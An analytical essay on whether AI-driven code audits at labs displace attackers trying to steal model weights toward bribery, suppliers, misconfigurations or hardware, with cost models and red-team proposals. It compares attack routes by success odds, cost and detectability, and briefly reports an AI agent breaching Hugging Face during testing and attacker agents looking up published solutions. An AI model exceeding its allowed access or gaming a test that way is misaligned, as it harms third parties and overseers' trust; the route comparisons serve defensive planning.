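An intelligence service that has lost an exploit gains little by switching to bribery or a supplier unless the new route gives it nearly as much access. Since 2023, people have obtained AI labs' secrets through insiders, suppliers and misconfigured systems, but no published case shows anyone copying the weights of a leading unreleased model from a lab's own servers. The known incidents are therefore better evidence of how attackers get in than of how they would steal weights.

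### What RAND's experts thought would work

RAND's 2024 report gives rough estimates of *q*, the chance that an attack on the new route succeeds. Its experts scored 38 methods for each of five levels of attacker, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. The table shows some of these scores for the top three levels. RAND groups the methods differently, so the table's division into routes is approximate.

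| Method | Route | Crime syndicate or insider | Standard state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using a zero-day | Software | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Social engineering | People | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribery | People | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | People | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Tampering with code the lab builds on | Suppliers | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
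| Using a vendor that holds the lab's information | Suppliers | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Exploiting wrong settings | Configuration | 40–60% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | Configuration | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Breaking hardware protections | Hardware | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

On these figures, a state loses little by replacing a zero-day with a deceptive phone call or a tampered package, and only somewhat more by using a bribe. For a top-priority operation, 20 of the 38 methods have a better than 80% chance of succeeding, and about 15 of those don't need a flaw in code.

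The scores are probably too high for a leading lab, because RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic security. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading labs were between RAND's second and third security levels. A method also counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so an 80% chance of deceiving an employee does not mean an 80% chance of stealing the weights.

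The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on bribery, suppliers and physical access. They also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. The estimates are therefore least reliable for states using non-software routes, the case that matters most for judging whether code auditing pushes attackers toward those routes.

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the list to 44 attack methods to cover a lab's research methods, adding risks such as former employees and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts at their May 2025 workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planted spies, as their top concern. The workshop took place before the large AI audits, so this ranking can't be a response to them.

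Expert opinion on supplier attacks seems to have shifted more. The 2024 experts gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of tampering with code that a lab builds on, while the later group thought even amateurs could feasibly carry out software supply-chain attacks. The two groups assessed different assets with different scoring methods, which may explain part of the change.

### What the routes cost

Publicly reported prices for the other routes are far below the $3 million that Crowdfense offered for a way into Chrome. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike said it had dismissed an employee who shared pictures of a work screen with outsiders. The criminal group ShinyHunters told reporters it had agreed to pay $25,000 for access, though CrowdStrike said nobody had broken into its systems. According to the security company Aviatrix, criminals asked $25,000 in May 2026 for nearly five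 gigabytes of internal code from the French AI developer Mistral.

None of these sums is the price of a lab's weights. A researcher with access to the weights may earn millions of dollars a year and would be risking prison, so $25,000 is unlikely to be enough. The price of a bribe also excludes the risk that the researcher will report the offer and alert the lab that someone is after its model.

For a state service, the routes compare roughly as follows. The entries are judgements based on RAND's scores and the incidents described below:

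| Route | Money | Time | Risk of exposure | Repeatability | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Low | Days or weeks | Low for a remote caller | Good until staff are warned | An ordinary employee's account |
| Bribing or planting staff | Moderate to high | Months or years | High for the recruit | Poor, though one recruit can steal for months | Whatever that person can open |
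| Suppliers | Low to moderate | Hours to months | High for a popular package, lower for one contractor | Usually once per supplier | Developers' machines, logins and code |
| Configuration | Low | Depends on finding a mistake | Low | Ends when the lab corrects the setting | Unpredictable |
| Hardware | High | Months or years | High during installation, lower afterwards | Poor | Possibly the servers that hold the weights |

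The service can use an exploit for a widely used product against many targets from its own offices. The other routes can replace it more cheaply for a single use, but few are both as repeatable and as unlikely to lead to arrest.

### Insiders

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from about May 2022 to April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding did not need an exploit or a stolen password to copy the files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

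Meanwhile, Ding was founding an AI company in China and telling investors it could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, but in September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

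The case supports RAND's high scores for insiders, but Ding took text files, which were small enough to remove gradually. Copying terabytes of weights would be easier to notice.

The material Ding took also has a different use from model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief with weights has a working model immediately, while stolen research methods are useful only to someone with the computing power and engineers to apply them. But those methods can improve several generations of models. A state that wants to catch up over ten years might prefer a researcher willing to disclose methods to a file of weights, and no code audit would affect that choice.

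An intruder at OpenAI in early 2023 also obtained ideas rather than models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the intruder got into an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI, on the grounds that no user or partner data had been stolen, Digital Trends reports. The company believed the intruder was an individual with no foreign ties. The published accounts don't establish how the intruder got in, so the case can't be assigned to a route.

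### Suppliers

A supplier can expose a lab without any mistake in the lab's own code. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed how people used one of OpenAI's websites, and copied the names and email addresses of some business customers. Mixpanel traced the break-in to deceptive text messages sent to its staff. The attacker got no model weights, but the customer list could help someone write convincing phishing emails.

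Tampered packages have brought attackers closer to the labs' own systems. On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a package programmers use to send requests over the internet. They had hijacked its maintainer's account, and Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The system that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded one of these versions automatically. It had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, largely because of the order in which the steps ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway.

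Six weeks later a criminal group called TeamPCP spread malware through another set of packages, TanStack. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). After the axios incident OpenAI had begun making its machines wait before accepting newly published packages, but these two didn't have that setting yet. OpenAI says it found no further use of the stolen credentials.

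The same campaign reached Mistral, where it infected a developer's device and led to malicious versions of Mistral's own packages, which were available for about three hours before being removed. Mistral (2026) reported no impact on its infrastructure, but TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company also confirmed that criminals had compromised a system for managing its code. Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied a second breach when similar code went on sale in September.

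These attacks take little effort per victim because one tampered package reaches thousands of companies. That scale also makes them easier to detect, since any of those companies may raise the alarm. A spy who wants to stay inside one lab for a year would probably prefer a contractor that few others use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 access given to a contractor let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began, though being able to use a model is far short of having its weights.

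Outsiders have leaked model weights without breaking into the developer, because the developer had already shared them. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. A lab that lets partners run its models on their own machines also depends on those partners' security.

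### Configuration

In March 2026, Anthropic twice exposed material by mistake, without being attacked. A wrong setting in its website's content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview earlier than the company intended. Later that month, the company exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

Misconfigurations are a poor substitute for software flaws when an intelligence service has a deadline, because the service can't make a lab misconfigure its systems. RAND's score reflects this, putting the chance of exploiting one successfully at 40–60% however large the operation. Less secure copies of sensitive data are more promising, and a service with enough staff can keep looking for them.

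Configuration mistakes also let attacks through other routes succeed. OpenAI blamed the axios incident on a setting that accepted the latest version of a tool instead of a fixed one. In June 2026, researchers from Hacktron AI, whose agent had found the BeyondTrust flaw, combined a software flaw with a wrong setting to reach OpenAI's internal code. They did this as security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

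*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the researchers first got into OpenAI's user forum through a flaw in a third-party component. The component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum software still used the old version. Address randomisation stopped the first exploit, but a newer Claude model came out the next day and quickly found a way past the randomisation.

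A mistake in the login system, which also controlled access to internal tools, then let the researchers take over an employee's account. They alerted OpenAI about three hours after entering the forum, and the company fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report. An audit limited to code that OpenAI wrote would have missed the first step, but preventing either step would have blocked this route.

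### Hardware

No AI lab appears to have publicly confirmed a theft through tampered hardware, perhaps because such attacks are rare or hard to detect. RAND estimates that a standard state operation has a 20–40% chance of breaking hardware protections but a 60–80% chance of planting a portable device, such as a doctored cable.

A compromised hardware component in a data centre could give an attacker access to the machines that hold the weights, and the lab can't remove it with a software update. But the attacker may have to choose the component before knowing where the lab will install it, and has no quick way to try again. Hardware therefore seems a poor replacement for a software exploit that an audit has just removed, unless the attacker started preparing years earlier.

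The defences are also slow and expensive. To protect against states, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest independently verifying where hardware comes from and replacing it often. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the start of a data-centre standard for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand states' top-priority operations.

### Stolen code and new exploits

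Attackers can also use a non-software route to find new software flaws to exploit. In September 2025 Google's investigators described a campaign by suspected Chinese spies using Brickstorm, the backdoor that stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. Since March they had found it at law firms, software suppliers and other technology companies. They thought the spies could use data stolen there to develop zero-days, and could get into customers' systems through the suppliers.

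In October 2025, F5, which makes network equipment, said state hackers had stolen some of its source code and information about vulnerabilities it was still working on. The vulnerability information may be more valuable than the code, because it spares the hackers from having to find those flaws themselves.

AI makes stolen code more useful because a thief can now audit it for very little money. If the lab has already audited and repaired the same code, the thief will find fewer flaws, so the audit has some value even after a bribed employee has copied everything. But an audit also produces a list of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In the earlier example of a team that falls behind, that list would grow to nearly 290 flaws, and an attacker who got the list through an employee could choose which flaws to exploit.

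### How AI changes these routes

AI has probably reduced the effort needed to deceive people more than it has made deception more persuasive. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested personalised phishing emails on 101 volunteers. Of those who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% of those who received a generic email clicked. Clicking a link is less serious than handing over a password, but the models in the study are now well out of date.

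By saving labour, AI could make some mass attacks profitable. In Florêncio and Herley's example, researching 1,000 bank customers at $2 each cost $2,000 and yielded $500. If AI did the research for 10 cents per customer, the same attack would cost $100 and make a profit. A state that wants to deceive one employee at one lab could already afford an expert, so it gains much less from cheaper research.

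Automation may also make voice phishing easier to scale. It has so far been harder to scale than email because a human caller can speak to only one victim at a time, a limit that automated calls would remove. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024), an automated caller spoke to 240 participants in a controlled experiment and persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been warned about such calls.

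Bribery and planted spies probably change less. AI can help a recruiter search for employees with debts or grievances, but someone still has to win the person's trust and deliver the money. But AI can make an existing insider more dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access may show employees information they aren't authorised to see. A spy who bribed one junior engineer might then get several teams' secrets.

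AI helps defenders most where the evidence is text. An AI system could have flagged the setting behind the axios incident along with flaws in code. If audits also cover configuration, attackers who move away from software flaws will find fewer misconfigured settings to exploit.

Firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, is harder to audit because the lab often has no source code for it. AI systems that can analyse compiled programs should help. AI systems can also check chip designs for mistakes or hidden functions, because engineers write the designs in specialised languages, but a clean design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Checking the finished chip still requires physical inspection or tests.

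AI can also search access logs for employees who copy unusual files. That might have caught Ding, but it would miss a researcher who describes an idea over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend guarding against such leaks by letting each employee know less, which slows collaboration.

### Why these incidents don't prove displacement

The incidents show that non-software routes work, but not that attackers chose them because code had improved. The 2023 forum intrusion, Ding's theft and the Mixpanel breach all happened before the large AI audits. The axios attack came before Project Glasswing, and it targeted a package used by all kinds of companies.

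The later cases are no better as evidence that code auditing pushes attackers to other routes. TeamPCP also attacked thousands of organisations at once, and no published account reports that it had lost an exploit against OpenAI or Mistral. Anthropic's disclosures in March were accidental and involved no attacker. The Hacktron researchers began with a software flaw, so their case shows that the software route still worked in June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to OpenAI's own agents during a test, so it does not show which route an attacker would choose.

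About ten incidents over four years are also too few to reveal a trend, and labs disclose some kinds more readily than others. A tampered package hits many companies, so a lab has little chance of keeping it secret and may have to ask customers to update. An employee's bribery may never become public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. If audits pushed spies from exploits to bribery, the number of publicly known attacks on labs might fall.

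## Whether partial coverage makes a lab safer

A code audit does not fix weaknesses in a lab's help desk, suppliers or hardware. On the weakest-link view, auditing only the code may not make the lab any safer, while on the defence-in-depth view it makes the lab somewhat safer. Both views can be right about the same lab, depending on which code the lab audits and who attacks it.

### An example with invented costs

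Suppose an attacker has to get into a lab's network and then gain higher privileges, meaning the rights needed to reach the servers that hold the weights. All the costs below are invented:

| Step | Method | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Deceiving the help desk | $100,000 |
| Getting in | Using a configuration error | $150,000 |
| Getting in | Exploiting a flaw in internet-facing code | $300,000 |
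| Getting in | Going through a supplier | $400,000 |
| Gaining higher privileges | Exploiting a flaw in internal code | $200,000 |
| Gaining higher privileges | Stealing an administrator's session | $500,000 |
| Both steps at once | Tampering with hardware | $3 million |

The cheapest path is a call to the help desk followed by an internal flaw, for $300,000. The lab can now harden different parts of its defences:

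| What the lab does | Cheapest path afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Help desk, internal flaw | $300,000 |
| Audits internet-facing code, so that getting in through a flaw costs $2 million | Help desk, internal flaw | $300,000 |
| Hardens the help desk, so that deceiving it costs $400,000 | Configuration error, internal flaw | $350,000 |
| Audits internal code, so that an internal flaw costs $1.5 million | Help desk, stolen session | $600,000 |
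| Hardens the help desk and audits internal code | Configuration error, stolen session | $650,000 |

Auditing only the internet-facing code makes one way in almost seven times as expensive but doesn't raise the cost of a theft, because the attacker can get in with a phone call instead. Auditing only the internal code doubles the cost of a theft, even though the phone call still works. This displaces the attacker from an internal flaw to a stolen session, but the lab still gains because using the stolen session costs $300,000 more.

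The value of an audit also depends on what else the lab has done. Suppose the lab has audited its internal code and raised the cost to attackers of both help-desk deception and configuration errors to $400,000. A flaw in internet-facing code is then the cheapest way in, and the whole theft costs $800,000. Auditing the internet-facing code raises that total by $100,000, to $900,000, whereas the same audit would have added nothing without the other measures.

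### Which attackers the lab stops

A group with $250,000 can't afford any of these paths, even if the lab adds no defenses. A group with $500,000 can steal from the unprotected lab. Auditing the internal code stops this group, but hardening the help desk alone doesn't. Stopping a group with $620,000 takes both measures. A group with $1 million, the top of the budget range for RAND's third level of attacker, can still afford the cheapest path in every row of the table.

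An attacker with $5 million can afford them too, with plenty left over. Even if the lab made every other method unaffordable, this attacker could pay $3 million to tamper with the hardware. To stop them, the lab would have to raise the cost of every method above $5 million, including hardware tampering, which code audits don't affect.

Mozilla's aim before it began its AI audits was similarly limited. It wanted to make Firefox exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would be reluctant to use one on a minor target. The weights of a leading model are valuable enough that a state may be willing to use such an exploit to steal them.

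Higher costs can still limit how many times a rich attacker tries. With $5 million, an attacker can afford 16 attempts at $300,000 each but only eight at $600,000. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one theft falls from 81% to 57%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because an attacker can often reuse an exploit or a stolen account and so pay less for later attempts.

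### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that each method has a fixed, known cost. Suppose instead that a flaw in internet-facing code is equally likely to cost $50,000 or $550,000, depending on whether an easy one exists. The average is still $300,000, but an attacker who checks first will use the flaw if it is cheap and otherwise phone the help desk for $100,000. Getting in then costs $75,000 on average. An audit that removes the easy flaw raises the cost of getting in to $100,000. A lab that compared only the average cost of each method would miss this $25,000 increase.

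The cost of stealing an administrator's session can change from hour to hour. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. If an administrator logs in to an ordinary employee's computer, anyone who controls that computer may be able to take over the administrator's account. Until the administrator logs out, the $500,000 step could become very cheap, and much of the gain from auditing internal code would disappear.

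Some attackers care more about staying hidden than about saving money. Suppose the chance of going unnoticed is 80% for deceiving the help desk, 90% for a configuration error, 95% for a flaw in internet-facing code and 85% for a supplier. At the next step, it is 90% for an internal flaw and 60% for a stolen session. Such an attacker with $1 million will use two code flaws, with an 85.5% chance of escaping notice (0.95 × 0.9). Auditing the internet-facing code makes the first flaw unaffordable, so the attacker switches to a configuration error and the chance falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). If the lab audits the internal code instead, the attacker has to use a stolen session at the second step and the chance falls to 57% (0.95 × 0.6).

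These gains depend on monitoring that can detect an intruder. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let AI agents attack a copy of its own research platform. One basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing the agents did, while a more advanced system flagged some of the activity, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. Hugging Face discovered its own break-in by linking several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and a longer attack path gives defenders more signals to link.

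Detecting an intruder is of little use if the response fails. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and defend simulated networks. On one network, a small AI model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model. But the small model didn't replace the stolen credentials, and it locked itself out. The attacker took control of 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

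Finally, some attackers cannot switch to other methods. Suppose ten groups have $1 million each, and four of them know only how to exploit software. The two code flaws those four need would cost $500,000 before any audit, $2.2 million if the lab audits its internet-facing code, and $1.8 million if it audits its internal code. Either audit stops all four groups, even the audit that added nothing against an attacker free to choose any method. The other six groups can still attack by other methods.

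### Partial hardening on simulated networks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested what happens when defenders protect only some of a network. The attacker was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it had an hour to capture data from as many machines as it could. The defending agents mostly restricted logins and tightened firewalls, so this was a test of hardening in general and not of code audits:

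| Network | Machines defended | Machines captured |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 |
| 6 machines | One of two web servers | 4 |
| 6 machines | All | 0 |
| 30 machines | None | 20 |
| 30 machines | One of ten web servers | 18 |
| 30 machines | One database server | 20 |
| 30 machines | One of ten employees' computers | 20 or 21 |
| 30 machines | All | 0 |

On the small network, the first web server had been hardened, so the attacker went through the second, which still had the same flaw. From there it used stolen keys to reach all four databases. The partial defence still protected two machines and delayed the first capture from 29 minutes to 53, or to 38 when the small model was defending. Defending the database server on the large network achieved nothing because the attacker never got that far, as with the audit of internet-facing code in the invented example.

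The zeros are less impressive than they look because, on the large network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. No lab could tolerate that on servers its staff and customers need. The paper also reports only one result for each combination of defence and defending model, so a difference of one or two machines could be due to chance.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each further step hinders an attacker. In its 1,148 simulated networks, an AI agent had to break into three machines in sequence. The best of four agents, running on the Chinese model Kimi K3, took the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. At each step after the first, about 13% of the remaining runs failed. At that rate, five more steps would halve the agent's success rate.

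An extra step that nobody guards is therefore a weak defence against a good AI agent. However, the agents were told which programs the target machines ran and which published flaws those programs had. When Kimi K3 received only the entry address and the objective, it completed 15.4% of the runs. An attacker inside a lab would probably know more than that, but less than the full list of programs and flaws.

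Simulations may also overstate what attackers can do. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that its tests don't show how AI attackers would perform against defended company systems.

### How an audit could leave a lab worse off

An audit may take resources from other defences. Suppose the lab in the example pays for an audit of its internet-facing code by cutting identity checks at the help desk, so that deceiving the staff costs an attacker only $20,000. The cheapest theft then costs $220,000 instead of $300,000, so the lab is easier to rob. If the lab made the same cut to audit its internal code instead, the cheapest theft would cost $520,000, and the lab would still be much harder to rob than before.

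The AI itself is unlikely to use up the budget. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine British government organisations used AI to scan their public code. They spent £13,000 on the models and got 407 findings, or about £32 per finding. But people had to check the findings and fix the real problems, and the Centre warns that poor filtering pushes this work onto security teams that are already stretched.

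AISI had the same difficulty. Having an AI agent review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the reported flaws were minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, so code review took more staff time than either of the other methods AISI tried. In many organisations, those engineers would also be the ones to improve the login system.

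A lab can reduce this conflict by auditing the code closest to the weights first and limiting how many findings reach its engineers. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calls simply producing more findings for people to check an "anti-goal". OpenAI also uses its models to search for misconfigurations and accounts with too many permissions, so the same tools can improve identity checks as well as code. OpenAI sells such tools, and Brockman gives no figures on how much safer they have made the company.

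False confidence is another danger. A newer AI model may find many flaws that an earlier one missed, as Mozilla discovered with Firefox. A lab that stopped after the first search might think its internal code was secure while an attacker with a better model could still find a cheap flaw. In the example, a theft would cost $300,000, the same as before the audit. The lab is worse off than before only if it acts on its mistake, such as by giving more employees access to the servers that hold the weights.

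The most serious objection is that audits may push attackers toward insiders, who are harder to detect because they already have permission to be there. This can increase the risk of theft even though bribery costs more. Suppose the cheapest attack from outside succeeds 30% of the time, and an audit of internal code raises its cost from $300,000 to $600,000. Bribing someone who can copy the weights costs $700,000 and succeeds 50% of the time. The attacker makes one attempt at most and chooses whatever gives the largest expected profit, which is the chance of success times the value of the weights, minus the cost:

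| Value of the weights to the attacker | Before the audit | After the audit | Effect on the chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | No attack | No attack | None |
| $1 million to $1.4 million | Attack from outside | No attack | Falls from 30% to 0 |
| $1.4 million to $2 million | Attack from outside | Bribe | Rises from 30% to 50% |
| Over $2 million | Bribe | Bribe | None |

The audit does harm only if the attacker wants the weights enough to pay a bribe but not enough to have paid one already. A state that values a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars would be in the bottom row, where the audit makes no difference. But if the state had been avoiding bribery for some other reason, such as the diplomatic damage from a spy's arrest, losing its exploits could lead it to take that risk.

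Several things make this outcome less likely. Most employees can't open the weights, so an attacker who bribes one of them still needs higher privileges, which are harder to get now that the lab has audited its internal code. Auditing also leaves any intruder fewer flaws to combine, a benefit Vander Stoep claims for Android's use of Rust. The five-step attack that AISI found on its platform would have failed if any one step had been unavailable.

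Switching to recruiting insiders is also hard for a group that has never done it, and even an experienced recruiter can handle only a few people at a time. Zhuo and colleagues argue that a shortage of skilled labour has long kept attackers from tailoring attacks to many victims, and that AI agents are removing this limit for software. Recruitment still depends mostly on people, but this protects the public better than it protects a leading lab, because a state may need to recruit only one of the lab's employees.

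A lab needs protection against insiders however secure its code is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest limiting what each employee knows and, from the third of their five security levels upward, running a formal programme to detect insider threats. If a lab doubles the cost of bribery while also auditing its code, an attacker in the third row of the table also gives up.

### Measuring the gain

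A lab can find out what an audit achieved by staging the same attack before and after it. Security teams call this a red-team exercise. It could start from a stolen account, on the assumption that somebody will eventually deceive the help desk:

1. The lab makes two copies of its systems, identical except that one has the audit's fixes. A dummy file stands in for the weights.
2. Human testers or AI agents start from an ordinary employee's account, with the same time and budget for each copy and without knowing which copy they have.
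3. They may use any method. If a method is too risky to try, they can pay for it out of their budget, for example by giving up a third of it for an administrator's session.
4. The lab records how far each attempt got, what it cost, which methods it used and when the monitoring noticed.

This exercise would measure displacement more directly than any public statistics on attacks, because the same attackers face both copies. If they reach the dummy file through internal flaws on one copy and through misconfigured permissions on the other, the lab can see that they switched and how much effort the switch took. The exercise also covers some insiders, since a stolen account has the same rights as a bribed employee's account. It can't measure the value of auditing internet-facing code. Measuring that requires tests that start from outside and include calls to the help desk.

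AI agents make it practical to repeat the attack often enough to get a reliable answer. If the audit cut the agents' success rate from 60% to 40%, the lab would need about 100 runs on each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At £150 a run, the 200 runs would cost £30,000. The lab would have to keep the audit's reports off both copies, because agents look for shortcuts. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker looked up published solutions online, and five of its 19 successes didn't count.

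No AI lab appears to have published such a comparison for a code audit. The closest is a two-week exercise by AISI, in which agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. They found a way to reach other researchers' work and data without any action by the victims. The attack took five steps that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed, and one model found it for less than £150. AISI fixed the misconfiguration that allowed the attack, but hasn't published results from a second round of attacks on the repaired platform.

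AISI plans to repeat the exercise as models improve. A newer model might get further even if the platform had become more secure. Running the old model again alongside the new one would separate the effect of better defences from the effect of a better attacker.

Between exercises, a lab could track the share of its accounts that have a path to the weights. Ngo cites a survey of company networks in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most critical systems. Software can map these paths from the lab's records of accounts and permissions, and the lab could recalculate the share every few hours to catch paths that open when an administrator logs in. The map would omit any flaw that nobody has found, so a low share would not prove that the weights were safe.

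Ngo also models where to place decoys, such as fake machines that no employee has a reason to use. The aim is to maximize the time between an intruder's first contact with a decoy and the takeover of the network's most powerful accounts. A lab could measure that time in each exercise and compare it with how long its staff take to shut an intruder out. If an audit lengthened that time from two hours to six, a lab that responds in four hours could now stop the takeover, but a lab that takes a day still could not.
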